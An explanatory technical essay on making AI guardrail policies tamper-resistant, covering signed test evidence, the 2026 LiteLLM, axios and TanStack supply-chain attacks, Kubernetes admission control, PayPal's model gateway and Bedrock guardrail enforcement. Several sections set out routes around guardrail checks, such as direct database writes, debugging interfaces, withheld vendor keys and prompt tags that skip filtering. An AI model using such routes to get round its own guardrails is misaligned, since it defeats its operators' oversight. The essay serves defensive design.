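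Provenance doesn't include test results, but SLSA has a second format, the verification summary, that can. In it, a trusted verifier states whether a file passed a check against a set of rules. According to Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, Oracle's software-checking tool, Macaron, uses these summaries partly to store the results of checks that would take a lot of time or computing power to repeat. The refund filter needs verification summaries for the same reason.

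SLSA's *Verification summary* lists seven checks for anyone relying on such a summary. They include confirming that the signature comes from a trusted key, that the digest matches the file, that the key belongs to the named verifier, and that the result is "PASSED". The last check is necessary because a summary of a failed test also carries a valid signature, so a loader that verified only signatures would accept a policy that had failed its test.

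The format needs additions before it can serve as evidence about guardrails. It has a field for the time of the check but none for an expiry date or the model version under test. A team can add its own fields, but software that follows the specification must ignore fields it doesn't recognise. A standard verifier would therefore accept a summary whose added expiry date had passed. The policy loader has to refuse any evidence that lacks these fields.

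The Update Framework, a design for secure software updaters, deals with stolen keys and outdated files. To limit the harm from a stolen key, its specification requires support for several keys per role and for a threshold, the number of keys that must be used to sign. If an update needs signatures from two of three keys, and each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that thieves obtain at least two is 3(0.02)²(0.98) + (0.02)³, or about 0.12%. The company can still sign an update when one of the three signers is ill.

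The Update Framework also protects against rollback attacks, in which an attacker presents files older than those the client has already seen. The old files have valid signatures, so the client also has to compare version numbers. In a freeze attack, the attacker hides the existence of a newer version. The framework counters this with signed statements of the latest version that expire quickly, so a client that stops receiving new ones can tell that something is wrong.

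*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the free signing-tools project Sigstore, calls these "heartbeats" by far the most controversial part of the design, because the threat they address is fairly narrow. They seem more worthwhile for guardrails, because an enforcement point that misses an urgent policy tightening is exposed whether an attacker or a broken network blocked the update. But a server has to sign heartbeats around the clock, and if it stops, every enforcement point raises an alarm at once.

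### The acceptance rule

The protections combine into one rule, which the loader applies to every bundle before it parses the contents. It accepts a bundle only if all six conditions hold:

1. The bundle's digest equals the digest in every attestation that the loader relies on.
2. Holders of at least *k* of *n* authorised roles have signed their approval, and they are *k* different people.
3. For every test on the loader's required list, an authorised test system has signed a statement that names the test and records a pass against the model version now running.
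4. The version number is higher than that of any policy this enforcement point has accepted. A restarting server may also reload the version it was already running, if the digest is the same.
5. None of the evidence has expired.
6. The evidence is for this environment, such as the production refund agent and not the test copy.

If any condition fails, the loader keeps the last known good policy and reports which condition failed. If a bundle meets all six, the loader then parses it and runs the sample requests, as described earlier, because signed evidence doesn't show that this server can run the policy.

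The list of required tests, the public keys and the value of *k* must stay outside the bundle. Otherwise an update could remove a test that the new policy would fail. Each key should also count for only one kind of claim, so that the test system's key can prove that a test passed but can't approve a policy in the safety team's name, and the safety team can't vouch for a test that never ran. SLSA similarly requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier.

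The third condition needs the most work to maintain. "Model" here has to include every component that affects the result, so for the refund filter it covers both the agent's model and the manipulation classifier. A new classifier makes the current policy's evidence out of date even if the policy hasn't changed, so before installing one, the company should test the policy with it and issue new evidence. During a gradual rollout, the evidence has to cover both the old and new classifiers, since both handle traffic. A company that rents its model from a provider should request a fixed version, since a general name may start to refer to a newer model without notice.

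Expiry dates can also cause an outage. If evidence expires after seven days, a server that restarts on the eighth day will refuse to load the policy it was running before the restart. The pipeline has to repeat the tests and renew the evidence for any policy still in use, well before the old evidence expires. The enforcement point also needs a clock that an attacker can't turn back.

The rule prevents a plain rollback because an older policy has a lower version number. To restore version 41, the team has to reissue its contents as version 43 with current evidence, and doing this in an emergency takes some preparation.

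### Four attempts to load a threshold of 0.9

Suppose the company requires approval from two of three roles: the refund product's owner, the safety team and the security team. The enforcement point is running version 41, with a threshold of 0.7.

| What arrives | What the loader finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 42, with a threshold of 0.9, approved by the product owner and the safety team, tested yesterday with the current model and classifier | All six conditions hold | Accept |
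| The same bundle, after an administrator has changed 0.9 to 0.95 in the policy store | The digest doesn't match the attestations | Refuse |
| The original version 42, on the morning after the company installed a new classifier | The tests used the old classifier | Refuse until the tests pass again |
| Version 38, which used 0.9 in a trial two months ago, with renewed evidence that has not yet expired | The version is lower than 41 | Refuse |

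Only the digest stops the edit to 0.95, because that value is within the loader's built-in limits. An administrator who typed the approved value, 0.9, into the management page would also fail, because the resulting policy would have no approvals or test results. But someone who copied the genuine version 42 onto the server by hand would succeed, which is harmless because that bundle has passed every required check.

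### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has long enforced a rule like this on its own software. Its Borg system runs programs across its data centres. Before Borg starts a job, a service called Binary Authorization for Borg checks the program against requirements set by the job's owners. The owners can require that the source code is in Google's repository, that a second engineer has reviewed it, and that a trusted build system made the program from it. They can also require the same review for configuration supplied with the job, such as command-line settings. If the program doesn't meet the requirements, Borg doesn't start the job.

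Owners who aren't ready for enforcement can use an audit mode, in which the service reports violations but lets jobs run. The service can also keep checking jobs after they start. A guardrail loader needs similar ongoing checks, since a policy that met all six conditions may no longer meet them after the model changes.

Google modelled SLSA on Binary Authorization for Borg. When it introduced SLSA in 2021, Google had used that system for more than eight years and required it for all production workloads. A company can therefore demand evidence at deployment on a very large scale and keep its services running.

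But a guardrail policy usually reaches a program that is already running, so a check that runs only when programs start would miss it. The quota policy that brought down Google's cloud services in June 2025, for example, was a database entry. To cover policies, the loader has to run the same kind of check each time new data arrives.

### LiteLLM, March 24, 2026

Two attacks in March 2026 show what happens when a release process has good checks but the place where users get the software doesn't require them. One was on LiteLLM, the model gateway mentioned earlier. Its developers distribute it through PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

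At 10:39 UTC on March 24, attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. Both contained code that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers apparently bypassed the project's release workflow and uploaded the packages directly. They didn't need to change the source code, and the company found no malicious code in its main branch. So neither code review nor tests in the release pipeline could have caught the malware.

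The attackers got in through one of the project's own security checks. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the pipeline ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, without pinning it to a specific version. They believe a compromised version of Trivy read the release credentials, which were long-lived secrets in an environment shared by every step of the pipeline. That environment held the credentials for PyPI and two container image registries. Three signing keys stored this way could be stolen together, so requiring signatures from two of them would add almost no protection.

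People who installed the package had little chance of noticing. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) points out that digest checks passed because the attackers published the files with real credentials, so the registry listed the malicious files' digests as correct. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers only after the attack. That system replaces long-lived passwords with short-lived tokens for a particular release workflow, and it supports attestations. Because LiteLLM was not yet using it, a missing attestation would not have looked odd. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted one clue, which was that the malicious version 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub. But FutureSearch found the malware because a mistake in it made an employee's computer run out of memory, so better-written malware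 might have lasted longer.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible, since PyPI carried out the quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would produce only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every one fetched a malicious version.

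Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, including those who ran LiteLLM's official container image. A digest chosen in advance from a good version protects against a malicious new release, but one fetched along with that release doesn't. LiteLLM has since started signing its container images and recommends that users fetch the public key from a specific commit in its repository, because a release tag is reliable only if the repository's rules stop people from moving it. Guardrail loaders also need a trustworthy source of public keys, and the simplest option is to build the keys into the loader.

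### Axios, March 31, 2026

A week later, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests. Axios is downloaded 101 million times a week, according to *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026). By the lead maintainer's account, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attackers had posed as the founder of a real company about two weeks earlier. They invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that some software was out of date and installed the supposed update. This gave the attackers control of the maintainer's computer and access to the maintainer's account on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages.

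The attackers used that account to publish version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later. npm removed both after roughly three hours. Meanwhile, other developers reported the compromise on GitHub, but the attackers used the maintainer's account there to delete the reports.

Axios had better protection than LiteLLM, at least for its newer 1.x versions. VentureBeat (2026) reports that legitimate 1.x releases came from an automated workflow and carried SLSA provenance. But npm also accepted uploads directly from the maintainer's account, so a release could reach users without going through the workflow.

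Installers could have detected the malicious 1.x release from npm's public records. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared the records for versions 1.14.0 and 1.14.1. The record for 1.14.0 linked it to the release workflow, while the record for 1.14.1 had no such link and showed a different email address for the maintainer. An installer that required the link would have rejected 1.14.1. This check would not have worked for 0.30.4, because axios still released 0.x versions with a long-lived token, so a genuine release would have lacked the link too.

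The acceptance rule would have stopped both axios releases, unless the attackers could also have obtained a second person's signature. But it would have worked only if signatures were mandatory. If a guardrail loader verifies signatures when they are present but also accepts unsigned bundles, an attacker can leave the signatures out. A team that introduces signing gradually therefore remains exposed until all its enforcement points, including the oldest, reject unsigned bundles.

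### Valid signatures on malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files under the names of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools. Unlike the malicious releases of LiteLLM and axios, these files had valid provenance. The provenance correctly identified TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the system that ran the workflow, so an installer that required all three to match would have accepted the files.

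SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains the attack. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. That code planted malicious files in a cache of downloaded packages that different workflows shared. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted files, which took the workflow's identity token from the computer's memory. The attackers used the token to sign and publish their packages.

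Several reports said the packages had SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, but npm's provenance meets only Level 2. Level 2 requires a hosted build system that signs provenance. Level 3 also requires the system to keep builds from influencing one another and from reaching its signing keys. The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 system would have prevented the attack. That seems right for the shared cache, but Level 3 would not have corrected the original misconfiguration, which attackers could have used in other ways, such as stealing passwords.

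The system that tests guardrail policies needs the same isolation. A policy file may be harmless data, but test scripts and the packages they import are programs, and one of them could sign a false result if it could reach the key. A separate service should hold the key, never release it, and get the results directly from the isolated test system. If the service signs whatever the pipeline submits, an attacker in the pipeline can get a false result signed without stealing the key.

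OpenAI had to replace signing certificates twice in 2026 because of these attacks. On March 31, the workflow that signs its Mac applications downloaded the malicious version of axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't obtain the certificate, partly because of the order in which the workflow's steps ran, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI attributed the incident to the workflow's use of a movable tag instead of an exact commit to refer to a component, and to its lack of a waiting period for newly published packages. PyPI gives three days as an example of such a period, which would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and axios.

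OpenAI then began to introduce waiting periods and checks on where packages came from, but two employees' computers didn't have them yet when the TanStack attack happened. The malware reached code repositories that contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign that anyone misused the certificates.

When replacing a key, the company should first re-sign the current policy and any emergency policies with the new key, then withdraw the old one. Otherwise, an enforcement point that stops trusting the old key may refuse to load its own saved policy at the next restart. OpenAI left the old Mac certificate valid for about a month each time for a similar reason, because revoking it at once could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine applications. While the old key is still trusted,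 requiring two signatures prevents a thief with one key from loading a policy.

A signer can also be dishonest or careless. According to SLSA, a verification summary doesn't protect against a malicious insider at the verifier. Requiring two signers helps only if both examine the change. For example, a product owner who wants fewer complaints and a colleague who approves everything will produce two valid signatures for 0.9.

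A signature also doesn't make a weak test stronger. In the earlier example, only 12 of the 3,000 attacks scored between the two thresholds, and a signed "passed" would hide that. The statement should therefore include how many tests fell in the range that the update affects, so that the loader can refuse a bundle if the number is too small.

Someone can also present only the favorable evidence. If an engineer reruns an unreliable test suite until it passes, the passing result still has a valid signature. The test system can expose the reruns by numbering its runs for each bundle and signing the number with the result. The loader can then refuse a passing result marked as run 14 unless a signed explanation accounts for every earlier failure.

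## Kubernetes admission control and the routes around it

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each container packages a program with everything it needs. Users describe what they want to run, and Kubernetes starts it on the cluster's machines, called nodes, and restarts it if it fails.

Nearly every change to a Kubernetes cluster goes through one program, the API server, so it is a natural place to put a check that nobody can avoid. The Kubernetes developers built a check there, called admission control, and also publish a list of ways around it.

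### From a request to a stored object

Suppose the company with the refund filter keeps the filter's policy in a Kubernetes cluster as an object, the Kubernetes term for a stored record. An engineer asks the API server to change the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. According to Kubernetes, such a request goes through these steps:

1. Authentication establishes who sent the request, for example from a certificate or a token.
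2. Authorization decides whether that user may perform that action on that object.
3. Some admission controllers can modify the object, for instance by filling in missing settings.
4. The API server validates the object's format, and other admission controllers accept or reject the result.
5. The API server writes the object to etcd, the cluster's database.

Steps 3 and 4 include admission control. Authorization can confirm that the engineer may edit the refund policy, but it doesn't examine the new content, so only admission control can treat 0.9 differently from 0.7. If a cluster has several authorization modules, approval from one is enough, but a rejection from any admission controller ends the request.

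Kubernetes modifies an object before validating it, so that the last checks apply to the final version. In xAI's July incident, code may have added text to Grok's prompt after the bot had loaded it. Validating last prevents that kind of mistake in Kubernetes, but only until the object is stored.

### Webhooks and expressions

A validating webhook is a separate program that the API server calls over the network. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that the API server sends the webhook the user's name, the operation, and the old and new versions of the object, and the webhook allows or forbids the change in its reply. For the refund policy, the webhook could refuse any change without signed test results. It couldn't run long tests itself, because the API server waits only 10 seconds for an answer by default and 30 at most.

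For simpler rules, an administrator can write an expression that the API server evaluates itself. An example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* is `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, which rejects any request to run more than five copies of a program. The limit can also be stored in a separate parameter object, so that the same policy allows 3 copies in a test environment and 100 elsewhere. A policy has no effect until it has a binding, another object that determines where the policy applies and whether a violation leads to a refusal, a warning or an entry in the audit log.

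An expression can compare the old and new versions of a policy, so it could reject any increase in the refund threshold. The rule would have to cover creation as well as updates. Otherwise an engineer could delete the old policy and create another with a threshold of 0.9.

`failurePolicy` determines what happens to a request if a webhook doesn't respond or an expression produces an error. `Fail`, the default for both, rejects the request, and `Ignore` lets it through. Kubernetes' *Securing Admission Controllers* suggests failing closed for critical checks, so that attackers can't bypass a webhook by disabling it. A check on guardrail updates should therefore use `Fail`. Expressions break less often than webhooks because they don't depend on a network or a second program.

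A webhook runs only on requests that match its rules, so its author can easily leave a gap. A rule that lists only creation and updates misses deletions. A rule set to match one API version exactly misses the same change made through another version, although the default setting catches both. Selecting objects by label is riskier, because the user who submits an object can often choose its labels and so skip the check.

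Emergency overrides can leave a similar gap. One of the built-in controllers sends container images to an outside service for approval, along with any notes the user has attached, such as a request to "break glass". Kubernetes doesn't validate these notes. If the service trusted them, anyone who could submit a program could switch off the check.

### Four routes that avoid admission control

Kubernetes lists four routes that avoid the API server's controls. Each exists because some part of the cluster needs it.

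The first involves pods, groups of one or more containers that are the smallest units Kubernetes runs. Normally the API server stores a pod's description, and the kubelet, a program on the node, starts the pod. The kubelet can also read descriptions directly from a folder on the node or from a web address. Many clusters use these static pods to start the API server itself, which can't check its own pod before it is running. But anyone who can write to the folder can run a program the same way. Kubernetes advises administrators to turn the feature off on nodes that don't need it, and to restrict and audit access to the folder on nodes that do.

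The kubelet normally registers a static pod with the API server so that it appears in the cluster's records. If the pod fails admission control, the kubelet doesn't register it, but the pod still runs on its node. The rejection makes matters worse, because administrators then can't see the running pod through the API server. In the graph described earlier, the API server doesn't dominate the node, because admission control governs only what enters the store and the kubelet controls whether a static pod runs.

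The kubelet also has its own network interface, which the API server uses to fetch logs and run commands in containers, and which monitoring tools use to collect measurements. Direct requests to this interface skip admission control and are not recorded in the Kubernetes audit log. Although it sounds read-only, permission to "get" the `nodes/proxy` resource lets the holder run commands in any container on the node, because some connections that carry commands begin as ordinary read requests.

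The kubelet's default configuration accepts anonymous requests, though most Kubernetes providers change this. Administrators should require authentication, limit which machines can connect, and grant narrow permissions. Techzine's *Kubernetes v1.36 enhances security and AI support* reports that version 1.36 made finer permissions generally available, so monitoring tools no longer need the broad permission.

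A direct write to etcd bypasses the API server. Only the API server and backup tools need access to this database, but etcd deployments rarely limit what each client may do. Any client with a certificate from an authority that etcd trusts can usually read and change everything, even if the certificate was meant only for health checks. Someone with such a certificate could set the refund threshold to 0.9 with no admission check or audit log entry. Kubernetes recommends using a certificate authority only for etcd, protecting the private keys closely, and restricting network access.

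The last route is the container runtime socket, a local connection point that the kubelet uses to start containers through the node's container software. Anyone else who can reach the socket can start containers too. Administrators should restrict it to the node's root user where possible and avoid exposing it to containers.

These remedies restrict who can use a route, but none adds an admission check to it. They work only while the file permissions, certificates and network rules stay correct on every machine. A 500-node cluster has one set of admission policies to maintain, but 500 runtime sockets and up to 500 static-pod folders to protect.

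### Startup and self-protection

A request can also pass through the API server without being checked against the policies that should apply to it. Ordinary policies and webhook configurations are objects in etcd, so they don't exist until somebody creates them. When administrators set up a cluster or restore one from a backup, the API server may accept requests before the policies are in force. Admission control checks requests, not objects already stored, so a forbidden program admitted during even a short gap would keep running after the policies took effect.

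Kubernetes also doesn't apply ordinary policies to changes in the admission configuration. If it did, a faulty webhook that rejected every change would also reject its own removal, and nobody could repair the cluster through the API server. Because of this exemption, a user with enough permissions can delete any ordinary policy, and admission control won't stop them.

*Securing Admission Controllers* recommends allowing only cluster administrators to modify webhook configurations. That reduces the number of people who can remove a check, but it doesn't stop an administrator from removing one by mistake or on purpose.

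### Policies loaded from disk

In 2026, Kubernetes introduced manifest-based admission control to remedy both gaps. The design document, *KEP-5793*, traces the idea to a 2020 proposal for webhooks, which the 2026 version extended to built-in policies. An operator puts the policies in a folder on the API server's machine, and the API server loads them before it accepts any requests. The policies don't depend on etcd, and nobody can view, change or delete them through the API server.

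The feature was alpha (experimental) and off by default in version 1.36. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026) announced its move to beta on August 26, 2026. The feature is now on by default but has no effect until an operator specifies a folder. Version 1.37 is the current release, and 1.38 is scheduled for December 16. Before the developers call the feature stable, they want feedback from at least two production users and stable use in production over at least two releases. That probably won't happen before 2027.

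Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* outlines a loading procedure much like the one described earlier for guardrail policies. The parser rejects unknown and duplicate fields. The API server will not start if any file is invalid, because the developers consider that safer than running without the expected policies. Once running, the server watches the folder for changes, validates any new version and swaps it in atomically. If validation fails, it keeps the previous version and records the error.

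A broken file can therefore stop an API server from restarting long after somebody saves it. If an operator saves one on Monday, the server keeps using the old policies, but it holds them only in memory. If it restarts on Thursday, it won't come back up until somebody repairs the file. Any other API server with a copy of the file will fail the same way when it restarts. Kubernetes counts failed reloads, so an alert on that count would give the operator three days to fix the mistake.

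Large clusters run several API servers, each with its own copy of the files, and Kubernetes doesn't synchronise the copies. It publishes a digest of each server's files so that operators can notice when the copies differ. The digests will still match if a distribution tool sends the same wrong file to every server. The loader also doesn't require a signature or test results, so it would accept a valid file that nobody had approved. An operator who wants to know that the files were approved has to add a check, such as comparing each published digest with the digest of an approved set of files.

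Policies on disk can apply to the admission configuration itself, because an operator can fix a bad policy by editing its file. The Kubernetes announcement of the feature includes an example policy that rejects any update or deletion of admission objects with a "protected" label. The example covers four types of object, while a similar one in *Manifest-Based Admission Control* covers six. With only those four types covered, an administrator could still delete a policy that modifies objects, even if it had the label.

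This protection also doesn't cover everything a policy depends on. If a protected policy gets its limit from a parameter object, somebody can change the limit from 3 to 100 without touching the policy. Policies on disk avoid this problem because they have to work without the database and so can't use parameter objects. A webhook likewise depends on the program behind it. Under `Ignore`, someone who can shut down that program can bypass the check, even if the configuration is well protected.

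Since version 1.37, Kubernetes has also, by default, stopped sending webhooks certain requests to check a user's identity or permissions. This applies even to webhooks loaded from disk, because a faulty webhook could block these requests and lock everyone out of the cluster. Kubernetes warns administrators about webhook configurations that name the affected types, but not about those that include them through a wildcard. Because an upgrade can narrow what a check covers without any change to its configuration, a guardrail team should repeat its drill with a forbidden policy after each upgrade.

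### Who can still change the files

Anyone with administrator access to the API server's machine can edit the files. They can also disable the feature or remove the folder from the server's settings, then restart the server. Whoever controls the tool that distributes the files can edit them too. The Kubernetes project also suggests delivering the files through ConfigMaps, a type of object for storing settings. But if the ConfigMap is in the cluster that the policies protect, anyone who can edit it can change the policies through that cluster's API server.

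The remedy therefore moves control from the cluster's administrators to the people who run the underlying machines. At a company where a central platform team runs the API servers for everyone, these are different people, so a product team's administrator can't remove the central team's rules. If one engineer has both kinds of access, the remedy mainly prevents accidents.

It doesn't close any of the four routes that avoid the API server. Someone with direct access to the etcd database can still delete a "protected" policy stored there, although they can't use that access to delete one on disk. Policies on disk are also harder for ordinary users to find, since the API server doesn't list them. Their names have a reserved ending that appears in metrics and audit logs, but a user whose request fails may not have access to either.

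### Counterparts in an AI deployment

The table pairs each Kubernetes route or gap with a similar weakness in a system that enforces guardrail policies.

| In Kubernetes | In an AI deployment | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Static pod from a folder on the node | Local configuration file on an inference server, the machine that runs the model | Send the file through the same loader as every other policy |
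| Direct request to the kubelet | Debugging interface that changes a threshold in memory | Remove it from production, or require the loader's evidence for each change |
| Direct write to etcd | Direct write to the policy database or feature-flag store | Limit write access, and check the evidence again at load |
| Container runtime socket | Shell access that lets someone start a second copy of the agent without its filter | Restrict access to the machine, and give refund credentials only to the approved copy |
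| Requests before the policies exist | Server that accepts traffic before its first policy arrives | Keep the server out of service until a valid policy has loaded |
| Deletion of an admission policy | Edit to the list of tests that a policy must pass | Keep the list outside the policy store, under different people's control |
| Label that skips a webhook | "Internal test" tag that exempts a policy update | Decide exemptions from the author's verified identity |
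| Policy file on the API server's machine | Public keys and outer limits inside the loader | Require several people to review each change |

Admission control is an incomplete model for a guardrail because it checks changes before they are stored but doesn't check reads. When the refund filter fetches its policy from the cluster, it receives whatever etcd contains, including a value that somebody wrote there directly. A guardrail therefore needs another check when it loads the policy. A closer model is how the API server loads its own policies from disk, because the API server is also where those policies are enforced.

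Refusing to start is also less disruptive in Kubernetes. While the API server is down, nobody can make changes through it, but programs that are already running continue. If the refund filter refused to start, the company would have to stop refunds or pay them unfiltered. The company therefore has a stronger reason to keep a verified last known good policy on disk, which the Kubernetes feature doesn't do.

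Kubernetes objects are also much easier to judge than prompts. A "privileged" container has broad powers over its node, for example, and an expression can test for the field that makes it privileged. Rule authors can still overlook cases. The sample rule in *KEP-5793* checks only a pod's main containers, while the version in the announcement also covers containers that run during startup or that somebody attaches for debugging. An expression cannot predict how a system prompt will affect a model, so an admission rule for prompts has to rely on signed test results.

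## Making every model request and agent action meet the policy

A validated policy applies only to requests that reach an enforcement point. If a second team connects its own agent directly to the payment service, that agent's refunds go unscreened, however carefully the first team tests its refund filter. To prevent this, the company has to control every route from its programs to a model, and from its agents to anything they can change.

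Many companies send model requests through a gateway, a server that checks each request and forwards the permitted ones to the model's provider. PayPal has published a detailed account of its gateway.

### PayPal's gateway

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that serves more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses. As of September 2026, it handled millions of requests a day, and about 200 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), across more than 100 models.

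Most of the gateway's policies control who may use which model and how much they may spend. For some uses, the gateway also checks prompts for personal and payment data and blocks, masks or replaces what it finds. The engineers list further safety controls as future work, so the paper provides evidence about how to deliver and enforce policies, but not about how well a guardrail recognises harmful requests.

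Platform administrators set rules for the whole company, and business-unit administrators set rules for their own staff within those limits. Suppose a business-unit administrator wants to raise each person's monthly spending cap from $200 to $300. The change goes through these steps:

1. The control plane validates the change against the same rules that the gateway enforces. For example, a monthly cap must be higher than the weekly one, and no cap may exceed a maximum that the platform administrators have locked.
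2. The change waits in a queue until a platform administrator approves it, unless the platform allows automatic approval. Nobody can approve their own change, and a rejection must include a comment.
3. The control plane saves the approved change, which can take effect at once or at a scheduled midnight.
4. A program builds a versioned policy bundle from the saved policies. Each copy of the gateway polls for new bundles and loads them without restarting.
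5. The management interface shows which revision is saved and which is enforced.

An approval can also be tied to the exact text the approver read. Otherwise the business-unit administrator could get $300 approved, then change it to $3,000 before it took effect. The paper presents this as an option, but a gate for guardrail policies should always require it.

Showing the enforced revision separately matters most when somebody tightens a policy in a hurry. A "saved" message could convince them the danger is over while the gateway is still applying the old rule.

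New spending rules normally start in shadow mode, partly because they count money people have already spent. If PayPal introduced a $300 monthly cap on the 20th and enforced it immediately, anyone who had spent $350 that month would lose access.

The paper describes approval only for changes that come from business units. It mentions no second approver for platform administrators' changes, which affect the whole company. Business-unit administrators can also turn a model on or off for their own staff without approval, but they can't turn on a model that the platform has locked.

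Gateway callers can identify themselves with signed tokens, but the paper doesn't report signing policy bundles or requiring signed test results. Someone who could write directly to the policy database might therefore get a well-formed policy enforced without approval, whereas the acceptance rule described earlier would refuse that policy.

Sasidharan and colleagues also list what the gateway does when something breaks:

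| What goes wrong | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that makes policy decisions is down | Rejects the request |
| It can't evaluate an access policy | Denies access |
| It can't evaluate a spending policy | Denies the request if the policy is in force, or logs the error in shadow mode |
| It can't finish checking for sensitive data | Doesn't send the request to the model |
| The policy or list of models is invalid at startup | Refuses to start |
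| A new policy bundle fails to load | Keeps the last known good revision |
| The metrics service is down | Serves traffic as usual |
| The client disconnects partway through an answer | Still records the usage |

Because the gateway fails closed on access, an outage would cut off the staff and products that rely on it. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, or about 26 seconds of downtime in a 30-day month, but it measured this internally and the paper doesn't explain how.

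In a benchmark, the gateway added a delay of 4 milliseconds at the median and 11 at the 99th percentile. No requests failed, even at about 2,260 a second, the highest rate the engineers tried. But the conditions were favourable. A simulated vendor always answered after 110 milliseconds, and all the simulated users shared one login, which the gateway kept in memory. The measurement also excluded any processing of the model's answer.

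The benchmark covered logging the caller in, finding the model, obtaining the vendor's credential and rewriting the request. The engineers warn that delays in production depend on which policies and features are in use. The 4 milliseconds is therefore best read as the delay added by sending every request through one place. A guardrail that uses a language model to read each request would add a much longer delay.

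### Withholding the vendor's key

Developers can easily bypass a gateway if they also have the vendor's key, the secret that lets a program use the vendor's models. An engineer who finds the gateway slow could call the vendor directly, and the gateway's policies would not apply.

PayPal's developers and applications have only internal credentials, which work nowhere except at the gateway. When the gateway accepts a request, it obtains a credential for the vendor and adds it to the outgoing request. The caller never receives the vendor credential, so a leak of an application's settings doesn't expose it.

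This removes the arrow from each application to the vendor in the graph of routes described earlier, so every route to the vendor's models passes through the gateway. Nobody has to trust the applications to use the gateway, because they have no other way to get an answer.

The paper gives this assurance for callers of the gateway's "unified API", which handles ordinary text requests, but not for voice calls, which take a separate path through the same gateway. It also doesn't describe any block on direct connections to vendors, so an employee with a personal account might still be able to connect directly. PayPal reports that "governed" AI traffic now goes through a single entry point, but that would be true however much other traffic bypassed it. A better measure would be the share of the company's spending on AI vendors that the gateway's records account for.

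An application can also use the gateway and still miss one of its checks. To turn on the scan for sensitive data, an application needs both a configuration for its use and a flag in each request. The paper doesn't explain what happens if a request leaves out the flag. The safest design would use the application's registered identity to determine whether the scan is required, so that the application couldn't switch it off.

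Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that because the gateway can obtain credentials for every vendor, an attacker who takes it over gets access to all of them.

A company can protect an agent's tools in the same way. If only the refund filter holds the payment service's credential, an agent that avoids the filter can't pay anyone. The second team in the opening example would then have to send its agent's refunds through the filter.

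### Guardrails that the cloud provider enforces

A company that uses models through a cloud provider can have the provider reject any request sent without safety filters. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from several developers, offers sets of filters that AWS calls guardrails, which cover things such as harmful content, banned topics and personal data.

Since March 2025, administrators have been able to require a particular guardrail for model requests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) explains that Bedrock returns an "access denied" error if a request doesn't name the required guardrail. The sample rules allow requests that name the guardrail and explicitly deny those that don't. The explicit denial is necessary because the user may have another permission that would otherwise let the request through.

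The rule can require either the guardrail's draft or a numbered version, which nobody can edit. If it requires the draft, anyone who can edit the draft can change the filters on live traffic without changing the rule. Another of AWS's examples accepts any numbered version, so a caller could choose an old one with looser filters. Requiring one specific numbered version avoids both problems, but the administrator has to update the rule whenever the guardrail changes.

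AWS also documents limits. Callers can tag the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should read, so a user can avoid the check by putting harmful text outside the tags. The guardrail still checks the whole response. Some of Bedrock's own services, such as the one that runs agents, make several model calls for each request, and not all of those calls include the guardrail. Those unguarded calls fail if the user's role requires a guardrail. AWS recommends a separate role for these services, but that role has to permit unguarded calls, so the company must control who can use it.

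AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a stronger control, which became generally available in April 2026. A company's central administrators can choose a guardrail, and Bedrock applies it to model calls from every account in the organisation. Applications don't have to name the guardrail, so it also covers teams that don't know about it. If an account or a request specifies further guardrails, Bedrock applies all of them and the strictest setting takes precedence, so a team can add protection but can't remove the company's minimum.

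This control has gaps of its own, most of which depend on how administrators set it up:

- Administrators can exclude particular models.
- A policy works only in the guardrail's own region, AWS notes, so administrators need a separate guardrail in each region where they want enforcement.
- In "selective" mode, the guardrail still relies on callers' tags. A January 2026 preview of the guide, AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), tells administrators to set the tag option to "ignore" to prevent bypasses, but the sample policy beside that advice sets it to "honor". Anyone who copied the sample would leave the gap open.
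- Models that don't support guardrails, such as those that turn text into numbers for search, return an error. This is safe but may surprise the teams that use them.

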